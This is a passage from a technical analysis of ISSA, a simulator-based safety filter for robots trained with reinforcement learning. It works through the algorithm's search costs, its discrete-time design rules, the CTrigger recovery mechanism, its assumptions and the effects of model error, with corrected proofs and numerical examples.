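A slightly larger k, the remedy from the previous section, closes this gap in every state. With n = 1, a robot approaching an obstacle is safe if its acceleration lies between a_min and −v_max/k and it does not turn towards the obstacle. If k exceeds the minimum, this interval has a positive width, |a_min| − v_max/k, whatever the robot's speed and position. A robot that is standing still or moving away has even more freedom, since it can accelerate away from the obstacle or turn away from it. Every state therefore has a box of safe accelerations and turning rates. If the motor commands map smoothly to accelerations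 and turning rates, there is also a box of safe commands, and one grid spacing can work for all states.

The proof's bound on the number of grid points also needs correcting. It divides the extent of the set of safe actions by the grid spacing, which would be right only if ISSA could locate that set in advance and search only inside it. For the robot at 0.9 m/s, the safe accelerations span 0.7 m/s², so with a spacing of 0.5 the bound is fewer than two queries to find an anchor. But a grid that starts at +2.5 and runs downwards first reaches a safe acceleration on its tenth query, at −2. The correct bound uses the full range of each action. It is larger but still finite, so Proposition 2 still holds.

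The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. With ten values per dimension, two dimensions give 100 points and twelve give a trillion. At a millionth of a second per query, a trillion queries would take more than 11 days. The search can end much sooner if safe actions are common, because even a coarse grid will then contain one. In the worst case, the search still finishes in a finite number of steps, but too late for a robot that needs an answer before its next action. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may be too slow for real-time use and could cause jerky movements, and they suggest running the grid search in parallel.

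### How close the result is to the nearest safe action

Proposition 2 of the 2021 conference paper by Zhao and colleagues guarantees a "local optimal" solution. The journal version uses the term "sub-optimal", which is more accurate, although its proof still refers to local optima. A local optimum is a safe action with no safe action nearby that is closer to the nominal one. AdamBA finds where a random line crosses the boundary, and moving along the boundary from there usually shortens the correction.

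The effect is easy to calculate for a two-dimensional action if the boundary is a straight line and the motor limits are far away. The shortest correction is perpendicular to the boundary, and a search at an angle θ to that perpendicular must go 1/cos θ times as far. The best of 3 random directions has a median angle of about 37°, which makes the correction about 25% longer than necessary. The median angle falls to about 23° (9% longer) with 5 directions and about 12° (2% longer) with 10.

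Zhao and colleagues measured how the number of directions affects learning for the wheeled robot in a task with four hazard zones of size 0.15. The table gives the results relative to those for 10 directions.

| Directions | Computation time | Of which simulation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.301 | 0.297 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.511 | 0.504 | 0.826 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

The return (total reward per episode) rose by about a third when the number of directions increased from 3 to 10. Using more than 10 brought no further improvement, which fits the calculation above, since more directions could shorten the correction by only about another 2%.

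Zhao and colleagues say that with infinitely many directions, ISSA would reach every boundary point and so find the best safe action. This is true only if the doubling steps never skip part of the set of safe actions. For example, the straight-line robot has only two directions, and with a first step of 0.3, the first phase fails no matter how often it tries them.

Random directions are much worse at finding a close correction when the action has more dimensions. In twelve dimensions, most of them are nearly at right angles to the shortest route. Under the same assumptions as before, the best of 20 directions typically gives a correction 1.9 times as long as the shortest one. Getting within 10% of the shortest would take about 80,000 directions. A robot with many motors may therefore get an action that is safe but far from the one its policy proposed.

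Each simulator query returns a value of φ, but AdamBA records only whether the action is safe. For a twelve-dimensional action, 13 queries would be enough to estimate how φ changes with each dimension, and a single search could then follow the steepest decrease. The estimate would be less reliable for a legged robot, because φ can change abruptly when a foot touches the ground.

### Computation time

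Zhao and colleagues also timed ISSA in a task with one hazard zone, using two simulated robots. Point is the wheeled robot with two actions, and Doggo is a four-legged robot with twelve. Each entry in the table is based on 200 runs without parallel computing. Success means the first phase found at least one safe action, however far from the nominal one.

| Directions | Point: time (s) | Point: success | Doggo: time (s) | Doggo: success |
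|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.023 | 96.2% | 0.068 | 80.2% |
| 5 | 0.038 | 100% | 0.116 | 90.3% |
| 10 | 0.076 | 100% | 0.228 | 92.5% |
| 20 | 0.160 | 100% | 0.461 | 98.1% |
| 40 | 0.302 | 100% | 0.910 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.737 | 100% | 2.190 | 100% |

The paper's experiments used 10 directions for Point and 20 for Doggo. The paper concludes that having more actions does not necessarily make the computation needed to find a safe one grow exponentially. The results support this for Doggo, where about half of the 20 directions led to a safe action. With the same number of directions, the search takes about three times as long for Doggo as for Point because each simulated step is slower.

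Safe actions were evidently common in these tests, and this matters more than the number of dimensions. Doggo needed the second phase in a fifth of the runs with 3 directions and never with 100, yet the time per direction was almost the same. If the times include the second phase, they also suggest that the second phase found anchors quickly.

These times are harmless during training in simulation, because the simulation pauses while the filter runs, but they would be a problem on a real robot. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels almost 8 cm in the 0.076 seconds that Point's search takes, and 46 cm in the 0.461 seconds that Doggo's takes. Searching the directions in parallel would help a great deal, because they do not depend on one another. If every direction ran on its own processor at full speed, the search would take roughly 0.008 seconds for Point and 0.023 seconds for Doggo.

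Zhao and colleagues also built a harder, artificial problem in which only half the range of each action dimension is safe. With m dimensions, the safe share of the action space is 1/2^m, which is one in 4,096 for twelve dimensions and less than one in a billion for 30. They increased the number of search directions exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the running time of a parallel version of AdamBA stayed nearly constant. The total computation still grows exponentially, so this works only with enough processors.

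### Other ways to find safe actions

Simulation takes about 98% of the computation time, so Zhao and colleagues propose replacing the physics engine with a faster learned model. Such a model makes errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Implicit Safe Set Algorithm*, Zhao, He and Liu (2023) list reliance on a dynamics model, even a black-box one, as a limitation of earlier methods.

Another option is to improve the search itself. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization* presents LB-SGD, an algorithm for high-dimensional problems. It adds a penalty to the objective that rises steeply near the edge of the permitted region, then follows estimated gradients with carefully chosen step sizes. With high probability, every point it tries satisfies the constraints. This is valuable when trials run on a real machine, but ISSA does not need it because an unsafe query in a simulator does no harm. A log-barrier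 method also has to start from a permitted point, so ISSA, which starts from an unsafe action, would first have to find a safe one.

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) presents a safety filter that needs no simulator. The paper proves that if the robot's drift is unknown, no filter can guarantee safety from the current state alone, even if it knows exactly how actions affect the motion, but that an arbitrarily short history is enough. The proposed filter measures how the state was just changing under the last action. When the robot comes too close to the edge of the safe set, the filter adjusts that action in a direction certain to move the state back towards safety.

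The method needs no search, so the amount of computation does not depend on how rare safe actions are. Unlike ISSA, however, it requires control-affine dynamics and information about the directions in which each action pushes the state and roughly how strongly. The actions must also be able to influence every component of the state directly. A robot that controls its acceleration fails this condition, because its position changes only through its speed. The method also does not look for the safe action nearest to the nominal one. Near the edge, it starts from the previous action instead of the one the policy proposes. The correction can also exceed what the motors can deliver, and Ray and colleagues suggest intervening earlier so that a weaker correction is enough in practice.

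## Sampling time and recovery from unsafe states

The proof that ISSA keeps a robot safe assumed that almost no time passes between control steps. Real controllers and simulators work in steps of length dt, the sampling time, and the robot holds each action until the next step (a zero-order hold). Later versions of ISSA adapt the safety index to such steps and add CTrigger, a rule that helps a robot return to safety from an unsafe state.

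### What goes wrong during a step

The continuous-time rule allows any action where φ < 0, but φ can rise above zero during a longer step. Suppose the straight-line robot, with k = 0.5 and a negligible σ, is 0.26 m from the obstacle and moving toward it at 0.5 m/s. Its index φ is −0.01, so the rule permits full acceleration. If the robot accelerates at 2.5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to about 0.2 m, the speed rises to 0.75 m/s and φ rises to about 0.18. The robot can still stop in time, but it has left the set of states that the guarantee covers.

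Turning causes a subtler error. The rate φ̇ describes how the index changes at the start of the step, but a turning robot faces a different direction by the end, so the same action then affects the distance differently. The change in φ over a step is dt·φ̇ plus terms in dt² and higher powers, which the continuous-time theory ignores.

Barrier filters have the same problem. According to *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021), meeting the continuous-time condition only at the sampling instants does not guarantee safety. The paper tightens the condition by a margin that bounds the error within a step, though a crude margin rules out many safe trajectories. Shuo Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) use a Taylor expansion in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* to estimate how much the barrier function can change between samples.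 *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) also uses a second-order margin, and its sampling time limits which decay rates the filter may use.

ISSA needs no such margin when it tests an action, because the function f simulates the whole step and φ(f(x, u)) already includes the higher-order terms. Longer steps still raise the questions of whether any action passes the test and whether φ ≤ 0 at every sample rules out a collision.

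### The toy experiment

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated unicycle, a robot whose actions directly set its forward speed and turning rate. The robot starts in a state that is unsafe according to the index, and a simple policy drives it forward at constant speed towards a fixed obstacle. The simulation runs for 100 steps of 0.01 seconds.

The experiment uses a special index. Let h be the distance from the obstacle's center to the straight line along the robot's heading, and let r and R be the radii of robot and obstacle. Then

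φ = (r + R)² − h²,

which is negative when the robot would miss the obstacle by driving straight on.

The experiment compares two corrections. The discrete-time correction is based on each action's effect over the full 0.01 seconds that the robot holds it, and with this correction φ fell steadily until it was below zero. The continuous-time correction is based on the action's effect over 0.00001 seconds, even though the robot still holds the action for 0.01 seconds. With that correction, φ jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60.

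This shows that a correction can lower φ at first but raise it by the end of the step. It is weaker evidence about collisions, since under this index a robot is also unsafe when it drives directly away from the obstacle. The comparison also involves only one simple scenario.

### The discrete-time design rule

For longer steps, Zhao and colleagues keep the same index but fix n = 1, which simplifies the analysis of the error terms. The other constants must satisfy these conditions:

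- σ is larger than the greatest distance by which the robot can approach an obstacle in one step.
- (η0/dt + v_max)/k ≤ min{−a_min, a_max}, where η0 is a positive constant.
- η = η0·|cos α|, where α is again the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the obstacle.

The engineer chooses σ, k and η0 in advance, and the filter recalculates η at every step. While φ is well above zero, a safe action must lower it by at least η.

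The straight-line robot shows where the second condition comes from. If it holds an acceleration a towards the obstacle for one step, φ changes by exactly

dt·(v + k·a) + a·dt²/2.

When the robot brakes, a is negative, so the last term helps lower φ. The proof leaves it out and requires the first term alone to lower φ by η0, which means −a ≥ (η0/dt + v)/k. This condition is hardest to meet at top speed, so inserting v_max gives the rule. The forward acceleration a_max appears because a robot that faces away from the obstacle may have to speed up to lower φ fast enough.

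With dt = 0.1 seconds and η0 = 0.01, σ must exceed 0.1 m, the distance the robot covers in one step at 1 m/s. The second condition becomes (0.1 + 1)/k ≤ 2.5, so k must be at least 0.44. With k = 0.44, full braking from top speed lowers φ by 0.0225 in one step, more than twice the required 0.01. Because of the omitted term, k = 0.39 would have been enough.

At top speed, the index now requires the robot to keep a gap of at least σ + k·v_max = 0.54 m, compared with 0.4 m under the continuous-time rule. The robot's actual stopping distance is 0.2 m. Shorter time steps do not necessarily reduce the required gap, as the table shows for η0 = 0.01.

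| Time step (s) | Lower limit for σ (m) | Smallest k (s) | Gap needed at top speed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

If η0 stays fixed as dt shrinks, φ must fall by the same amount in less time, which requires a larger k. Reducing η0 along with dt avoids this increase. With η0 = 0.001 at a step of 0.01 seconds, k can stay at 0.44 and the gap drops to 0.45 m.

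In the 2024 preprint, Zhao and colleagues omit the division by k from the second condition, so it compares a speed with an acceleration. The journal paper corrects this.

### Why η depends on the angle

Braking changes the distance to an obstacle only to the extent that the robot is heading towards or away from it. When the robot passes sideways, at α = 90°, braking has no immediate effect on ḋ, so a fixed η could require a decrease that no acceleration can achieve. Multiplying η0 by |cos α| reduces the required decrease in the same proportion as the effect of braking.

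Proposition 3 uses this to show that a safe action exists in every state. The proof uses an action that keeps α constant, so its rate of change w is zero. The robot brakes fully if it is heading towards the obstacle and accelerates if it is heading away. In both cases |cos α| appears in every term of the condition and cancels, leaving the design rule. As before, the proof assumes that only one obstacle at a time is critical, but an obstacle now counts as critical if its index could reach zero within one step.

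### The error terms and the longest permitted step

A safe action with w = 0 exists for any step length, but a robot recovering from an unsafe state sometimes has to turn. For that case, the proof needs a limit on the error terms. It writes the index after one step as

φ + dt·φ̇ + dt²·φ̈/2 + Δ,

where the remainder Δ collects all terms from dt³ onwards. If the robot holds a and w constant during the step, each further derivative of the distance brings in another factor of w. Lemma 7 adds up the resulting series and finds

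Δ ≤ Δ_max·dt²·(e^(|w|·dt) − 1), with Δ_max = (a_m + v_max·w_m)·(1 + k·w_m).

Here a_m and w_m are the largest magnitudes of a and w. The bound is zero when w = 0, which is why the existence proof could omit the remainder.

Suppose a planar robot has the same top speed and braking as the straight-line robot, and w can reach 4 rad/s, the turning limit in the ISSA experiments. With dt = 0.05 seconds and k = 0.44, Δ_max is about 18. The remainder is then at most 0.01 at the full turning rate and at most 0.001 at a tenth of that rate.

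Turning away from an obstacle lowers φ, but the proof must ensure that this benefit exceeds the possible error. It therefore assumes that

a_min/2 + v_max/(4·dt) > (a_m + v_max·w_m)·(−a_min/v_max + w_m)·dt.

The left side shrinks and the right side grows as the step gets longer. For the planar robot, the condition becomes −1.25 + 0.25/dt > 42.25·dt, so the longest permitted step is about 0.064 seconds. Without turning, the limit would be about 0.124 seconds, so the 0.1-second step was acceptable for the straight-line robot but would be too long for the planar robot.

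The limit also affects how much computation the filter can do. Without parallel computing, the filter's search on the wheeled robot Point fits within the permitted time step with 5 directions but not with 10.

### How a robot can circle without recovering

A positive η makes φ fall while the robot is unsafe, but η is zero when α = 90°. Suppose a marked zone on the floor has a radius of 1 m, counting the robot's size, and the planar robot drives in a circle of radius 0.9 m around the zone's center. Its distance from the center stays constant, so ḋ = 0. With σ = 0.06, the index φ is 0.06 + 1 − 0.9 = 0.16 at every step. The filter only requires that φ not rise, so the robot can circle inside the zone forever.

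CTrigger, the convergence trigger, prevents this. It checks the action that ISSA has chosen and replaces it only if φ > 0 and |cos α| is below a small threshold, meaning that the robot is moving almost sideways to the obstacle. What it does next depends on the robot's speed:

- Below half of top speed, it looks for a safe action that changes the speed at no less than half of min{−a_min, a_max}. The robot accelerates if cos α < 0 and brakes if cos α ≥ 0.
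- At half of top speed or more, it looks for a safe action that turns the robot at no less than half of w_trigger, a turning rate that the robot can always reach at such speeds.

The speed matters because turning changes ḋ only if the robot is moving. A turn at low speed would do little to lower φ.

The threshold is the smaller of √3/2 and Δ_min/2, where Δ_min is the smallest change in cos α that such a forced turn can produce in one step. The turn is therefore large enough to move |cos α| past the threshold. If w_trigger is 4 rad/s and the step is 0.05 seconds, the forced turn is at least 0.1 radians and Δ_min is about 0.046. CTrigger then acts only when α is within about 1.3° of a right angle.

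For the circling robot, α is exactly 90° and the speed is 1 m/s, so CTrigger forces a turn. Turning towards the center would raise φ, so only a turn away from the center counts as safe. After one step at 2 rad/s, α is about 96° and the robot is moving outward at 0.1 m/s. With k = 0.44, φ falls from 0.16 to about 0.11.

CTrigger samples actions uniformly and does not look for the one nearest to the nominal action. Zhao and colleagues note that stronger forced actions would end the sideways motion sooner but take longer to find, and that requiring half of each limit worked well in practice. They estimate w_trigger and Δ_min from simulated movements. The proof requires the true Δ_min, but a finite sample can miss the worst case, so the measured value may be larger than the true one.

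### Theorem 2 and the recovery time

Theorem 2 states that ISSA with CTrigger makes the invariant safe set forward invariant and guarantees finite-time convergence to it. The convergence part rests on Proposition 4, which shows that a robot starting with φ > 0 reaches φ ≤ 0 in fewer than

φ / (η0·c) · (v_max/min{−a_min, a_max} + 1)

steps, where φ is the starting value and c is CTrigger's threshold for |cos α|.

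The first factor is the number of times φ must decrease. ISSA lowers φ by at least η0·c whenever |cos α| is at least c. The second factor is the longest the robot can go without such a decrease. These gaps occur because CTrigger may need several steps to build up speed and one more to turn.

Once φ ≤ 0, the robot may still be inside a forbidden zone, but it must be moving outward faster than σ/k. With σ = 0.06 and k = 0.44, that is about 0.14 m/s, so a robot 0.1 m inside the edge leaves in less than 0.75 seconds.

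### Problems with the recovery bound

The bound in the paper uses v_max/min{−a_min, a_max} as a number of iterations, but this expression is a time in seconds. It is the time needed to go from rest to half of top speed at half of the maximum acceleration, which is 0.4 seconds for the planar robot. Treating 0.4 as a number of iterations would mean that the robot reaches this speed in less than one step. The correct number is the time divided by dt, or 8 steps of 0.05 seconds.

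For the circling example with η0 = 0.005, the printed formula gives about 2,000 steps, or 98 seconds. The corrected formula gives about 12,600 steps, or more than ten minutes. Both bounds are finite, so the mistake changes the numerical value but does not affect the theorem. Both are also very pessimistic because they assume the smallest possible decrease in φ at each step, while the forced turn above lowered φ by more than 400 times that amount.

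A more serious problem is that in the proof, CTrigger brings a slow robot up to half of top speed, but in the algorithm, it makes the robot brake when cos α ≥ 0. The robot brakes because speeding up towards the obstacle could raise φ, but braking does not give it the speed it needs for the forced turn.

A robot that can reverse avoids this problem by braking to a standstill and then continuing to accelerate backwards, away from the obstacle. For the argument to work, v must be the speed in the direction of travel and α must be the angle from that direction, so that cos α becomes negative when the robot reverses. The paper instead measures α from the robot's heading and does not allow negative values of v. The maneuver can also take up to twice as long, which would raise the bound in the example to about 20 minutes.

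Even then, a robot at exactly 90° needs an extra rule, because reversing leaves cos α at zero and CTrigger would make it brake again. For a robot that cannot reverse, the printed proof does not establish finite-time convergence.

The paper also uses w_trigger in two senses. The algorithm defines it as a turning rate the robot can physically reach, while Lemma 9 uses it for a rate below which any turn is certain to be safe. If the second rate were less than half of the first, the search for a safe turn might fail. For the planar robot with steps of 0.05 seconds, the lemma's inequality holds up to 4 rad/s, so the difference is harmless there.

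### Does φ ≤ 0 still prevent collisions?

The other half of Theorem 2, forward invariance, relies on σ. Let g be the distance between the robot and the edge of the forbidden circle. If g is larger than the distance the robot can cover in one step, it cannot reach the edge before the next sample. If g is smaller, it is also smaller than σ, and φ ≤ 0 then requires

ḋ ≥ (σ − g)/k > 0,

so the robot must be moving away.

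Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that the distance will be larger at the next step. That does not follow, because ḋ is the rate at the start of the step and a held action can reverse it. For example, the straight-line robot with dt = 0.1 seconds, σ = 0.11 and k = 0.44 may be moving away at only 0.023 m/s when it is 0.1 m from the edge. If it then accelerates towards the obstacle at 2.5 m/s², it ends the step about 0.01 m closer.

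The robot is still outside the forbidden circle, and the filter would reject this action anyway. The filter also requires φ ≤ 0 at the end of the step, which makes the argument valid. If the robot ends the step moving towards the obstacle, φ ≤ 0 means it is at least σ from the edge. It first moved out and then only partly back, so it cannot have crossed the edge during the step.

In the remaining case, the robot moves away at both ends of the step but dips inward in the middle. The straight-line robot cannot do this because its speed changes at a constant rate. The planar robot would have to stop momentarily and turn through a right angle within the step. With σ = 0.06, k = 0.44 and dt = 0.05 seconds, crossing the edge in this way would require a total speed change of about 0.24 m/s, but the robot can manage only 0.125 m/s. Forward invariance therefore holds for this robot, including between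 samples.

*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) warns that discrete-time barrier conditions enforce safety only at the sample times, so brief violations can occur in between. The closest parallel to σ is in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024), which also compares the barrier's values at successive samples and adds a margin to ensure safety at all times.

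For practical use, Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a further safety margin by subtracting a constant σ* from the limit on the next value of φ, where σ* also exceeds the distance the robot can approach in one step. This works if the robot starts with φ ≤ −σ*. But during recovery, φ would have to fall by more than 0.05 in each 0.05-second step, and full braking from top speed lowers it by only about 0.008. The proof that a safe action exists does not cover this stricter condition.

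### The recovery experiment

To test convergence, Zhao and colleagues started two robots from the same unsafe state in 20 trials. One used a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method with no safety constraint, and the other used PPO with ISSA and CTrigger. The robot with ISSA and CTrigger returned to the specified safe set within 100 steps in every trial. With PPO alone, the cost fluctuated without settling at zero.

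The result is consistent with the theorem, but it provides little evidence of CTrigger's effect. The experiment did not include ISSA without CTrigger, so the recovery may be due to ISSA alone. CTrigger acts only when the robot moves almost sideways to an obstacle, and the paper does not report how often that happened. The plotted cost measures whether the robot is inside a forbidden area, so it can fall to zero while φ is still positive. The test therefore does not show convergence to the smaller invariant safe set.

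It is also unclear whether the experiments followed the discrete-time rule. The paper's list of settings omits σ and gives η = 0 for all tasks, while the proof of convergence requires a positive η0. In *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA)*, Tairan He's code repository for the 2021 conference paper, the example command uses n = 1, k = 1 and σ = 0.04. At a top speed of 1 m/s, that σ would satisfy the rule only for steps shorter than 0.04 seconds.

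## What the guarantee assumes about the robot, the obstacles and the model

The theorems about ISSA guarantee that the robot stays safe if certain assumptions hold. Zhao and colleagues state three groups of assumptions formally and describe each group as "easy to meet in practice". Other assumptions appear only in their description of the problem, and the most demanding of these is that the model correctly predicts the robot's next state.

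### What the method does not need

ISSA needs neither equations of motion nor gradients, and the action may affect the motion in any nonlinear way. The engineer needs only the robot's kinematic limits to design the index. The 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues presents this as the method's main advantage over filters that require equations of motion.

The guarantee still requires some smoothness. Zhao and colleagues' 2021 conference paper assumes that f is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the state or action changes the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The journal version omits this condition, but its grid search finds a safe action only if the set of safe actions contains a small box, so neighboring actions must have similar effects. This may not hold for a legged robot if a slight change in action determines whether its foot catches a step or just misses it.

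### Known limits on speed, acceleration and turning

The guarantee first assumes that the engineer knows bounds on v, a and w. The rule for k uses two of these bounds, the top speed and the strongest braking. The bounds also limit how fast each φ_i can change, which the proofs for several obstacles require.

All three quantities are relative to the obstacle, so the robot's data sheet is not enough. Suppose a person can walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s. The highest closing speed is then 2.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and k must be at least 1 second instead of the 0.4 seconds calculated from the robot's own limits. If the person can also speed up by 1 m/s², the robot can reduce the closing speed at only 1.5 m/s². This raises the minimum k to 1.67 seconds and the required gap at the highest closing speed to more than 4 m.

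The turning rate w has a similar complication because it measures how fast the angle α changes, and α also changes when the robot drives past an obstacle without turning. If the robot passes at 1 m/s, 0.15 m from the obstacle's center, the direction to the obstacle rotates at 6.7 rad/s. Adding the robot's own turning limit of 4 rad/s means w can reach 10.7 rad/s, which reduces the longest time step that the discrete-time proof permits from about 0.064 to 0.035 seconds.

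Zhao and colleagues argue that w is bounded because the robot's motion around the obstacle is bounded. This is true if the robot keeps some distance from the obstacle's center. But a robot recovering from inside a floor zone may drive across the center, where the obstacle's direction flips from ahead to behind, and w then has no finite bound.

The proof for longer steps also uses an action with w = 0. Near a small obstacle, this action would require the robot to turn faster than it can. Driving straight works instead if the obstacle is stationary and the robot does not stop during the step, because the curvature of the distance then only adds to the decrease in φ.

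### Reaching any acceleration and turning rate within one step

The second assumption is that for every pair of a and w values within the bounds, some command makes the robot reach that pair within one sampling period. This lets the proofs work with a and w directly. In their 2024 preprint, Zhao and colleagues required only that such a command exist, and the journal version adds the time limit. In the experiments, the low-level controller reaches the desired pair in at most 6 milliseconds.

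This time limit conflicts with Theorem 1, which assumes that the sampling period approaches zero. No real motor can respond that quickly, so the theorem describes an idealized robot. Theorem 2 allows longer steps but assumes that a and w are constant throughout each step, so even a 6-millisecond delay can matter. If the straight-line robot uses steps of 0.02 seconds and the smallest permitted k of 0.6, and its braking builds up linearly over 6 milliseconds, full braking from top speed lowers φ by about 0.006, but the filter requires 0.01. A slightly larger k solves this.

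Zhao and colleagues say that most wheeled and tracked robots meet the assumption if the torques on their wheels or tracks can be controlled independently. For stationary obstacles, the proof that a safe action exists needs much less than they assume. Being able to brake in a straight line is enough, so a car qualifies even though it cannot turn on the spot. A running four-legged robot is a harder case because it cannot brake while all its feet are off the ground, however it moves its joints.

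### Obstacles that move

The paper allows obstacles to move, but its proofs implicitly restrict that motion by using ḋ = −v·cos α, with α measured from the robot's heading. This formula is correct for a stationary obstacle, because the relative motion then follows the heading.

Suppose instead that the robot stands still, facing north, and a person approaches from the east at 1 m/s. Here v is 1 m/s and α is 90°, so the formula gives ḋ = 0 even though the person is getting closer. Measuring α from the direction of the relative motion would correct the formula. But the second assumption would then require the robot to accelerate westward at once, which it can't do because its wheels point north. With n = 1, φ initially rises at a rate of 1 per second whatever the robot does. If φ is zero when this happens, the filter has no safe action.

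The experiments do not test this case, since all their obstacles are fixed pillars or stationary zones on the floor.

### One critical obstacle at a time

The proofs assume that at most one obstacle is critical at any moment, so the filter can deal with obstacles one at a time. A corridor almost always violates this assumption. ISSA treats every obstacle as a circle, so a long wall becomes either one huge circle that blocks the corridor or a row of small circles, several of which are close to the robot at once.

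For stationary obstacles and n = 1, however, the robot can stay safe without this assumption. When it drives straight with acceleration a, the index for each obstacle changes at the rate

φ̇_i = (v + k·a)·cos α_i − k·v²·sin²α_i / d_i.

If the robot brakes with a = −v/k, the first term is zero for every obstacle and the second is never positive, so this one action keeps all the indices from rising. The design rule ensures that the robot can brake this hard. For longer time steps, a = −v/(k + dt/2) has the same effect.

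Recovery from an unsafe state is different, because the filter then requires φ to fall. Suppose a robot stands crosswise in a narrow corridor, between a pillar in front and another behind, with a total clearance of 0.08 m. With σ = 0.06 and n = 1, its two indices are

φ_front = σ − g_front + k·v and φ_back = σ − g_back − k·v.

Their sum is 2σ − 0.08 = 0.04, whatever the robot's speed or position along the line. The larger index is therefore at least 0.02, so moving forwards or backwards cannot bring both to zero. If the robot is standing still in the middle with η0 = 0.005, both indices are 0.02 and the filter requires both to fall to 0.015. Lowering one raises the other, so no acceleration is safe. Turning does not help at first because the robot is not moving.

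The same margin can keep a robot out of a gap it would fit through. A robot midway between two posts with 0.04 m to spare on each side has φ = 0.02 for both posts, so a robot that starts outside the gap cannot enter. It stays safe but cannot reach a goal on the other side.

When obstacles move, violating the assumption can cause a collision, for example if the robot is caught between a wall and an approaching cart. Zhao and colleagues leave densely cluttered environments to future work, noting that these need new theory and new algorithms.

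### Deterministic motion and full knowledge of the state

ISSA assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The proofs depend on this because the filter approves an action based on one simulated outcome. If a wheel grips on one attempt and slips on the next, the real step may not match the simulated one. Zhao and colleagues expect that methods from robust control can extend ISSA to random dynamics, but they do not do this themselves.

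The filter also needs the current state, including the positions and velocities of the obstacles. With n = 1, an error of δ_d in the distance and δ_v in its rate of change can shift φ by δ_d + k·δ_v. For k = 0.44, errors of 5 cm and 0.1 m/s add up to about 0.09, more than the margin σ of 0.06 in the earlier example. The index does not include obstacles that the sensors miss.

If obstacles move, f must also predict their motion. If a person accelerates towards the robot at 2 m/s², then after a 0.05-second step φ is about 0.05 higher than f would predict if it assumed a constant walking speed.

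In the experiments, the policy receives simulated sensor readings, including distances from lidar (a laser range finder). But the filter starts its predictions from the simulator's exact state, so the results do not show how it would perform with a state estimated from real sensors.

### A model that the filter can query repeatedly

For each correction, the filter must try many actions from the same starting state. It can reset a simulator after each trial, but it cannot undo an action on a physical robot. Using the filter on a physical robot therefore requires a separate model that the filter can set to the robot's current state. That state may include quantities no sensor measures directly, such as the weight of a load or the internal memory of the motor controller.

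The queries also take time, which the proofs ignore. By the time the robot starts the action chosen for state x, it has already left x. An engineer can compensate by predicting where the robot will be when the search ends and searching from that state, but the filter then depends on one more prediction.

### What a model error does

Zhao and colleagues state that they do not analyze the accuracy of the black-box model. An error could arise if the straight-line robot drove down a ramp of just under 3° towards an obstacle while the simulator assumed a flat floor. Gravity would then add 0.5 m/s² of forward acceleration that the filter does not account for.

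Let k = 0.44, σ = 0.06 and dt = 0.05 seconds, with η = 0 as in the paper's list of experimental settings. The policy keeps driving forward, and the filter always chooses the weakest braking that should keep φ from rising, but φ actually rises by about 0.012 per step. If the robot is at top speed when φ reaches zero, it hits the obstacle less than a second later at about 0.33 m/s. The brakes could easily have stopped it, even on the ramp.

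If the engineer knows that the predicted index can be wrong by at most e, the filter can demand a correspondingly lower value:

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0} − e.

Even if the prediction is too low by the full amount e, the true index then meets the original condition. For the straight-line robot, this has the same effect on the design rule as increasing η0 by e:

((η0 + e)/dt + v_max)/k ≤ min{−a_min, a_max}.

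The smallest permitted k therefore increases with e. But e also depends on k, because k multiplies the speed in the index. If the predicted acceleration can be wrong by A, the predicted speed can be wrong by A·dt and the position by A·dt²/2, so

e = k·A·dt + A·dt²/2.

Substituting this into the rule gives the following values for η0 = 0.005.

| Acceleration error A (m/s²) | Index error e | Smallest k (s) | Gap needed at top speed (m) |
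|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.36 |
| 2.5 | – | none | – |

A small error requires little extra distance; on the ramp, 12 cm is enough. The extra distance needed rises steeply as A approaches 2.5 m/s², the robot's full braking. At that point, it is impossible to tell from the model whether braking will slow the robot at all, and no k is large enough.

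*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) tightens the filter's condition in this way, using a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty. The paper's rule for k also contains a fraction that grows without limit as the model error approaches the change in ḋ the robot can achieve.

### When no k is large enough

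In the plane, the tightened condition can fail even with a fairly accurate model. Suppose the robot is standing still near a stationary obstacle, with its heading perpendicular to the line between them, and φ = 0. The condition requires the predicted φ to fall to −e. But d̈ = −a·cos α + v·w·sin α is zero for every action, because cos α and v are both zero, so to first order the robot cannot lower φ.

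Over a finite step, the robot can accelerate and turn away at the same time. With an acceleration of 2.5 m/s², a turning rate of 4 rad/s and a step of 0.05 seconds, ḋ increases by about 0.026 m/s. If the robot were facing directly away from the obstacle, the same acceleration would increase ḋ by 0.125 m/s.

Now suppose the model's acceleration error is 0.6 m/s², so its prediction of ḋ can be off by 0.03 m/s per step. For a head-on approach, k = 0.59 compensates for this. In the perpendicular position, the best action gains less than the possible error. Raising k multiplies both by the same factor, so no k works. Shorter steps make the problem worse, because the possible gain shrinks with the square of the step length, while the error shrinks only in proportion to it.

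In the 2022 paper, Zhao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that in every state, some action raises ḋ by at least a fixed positive amount, a property they call crucial to their proof. In the perpendicular position, the amount is too small to leave much room for model error.

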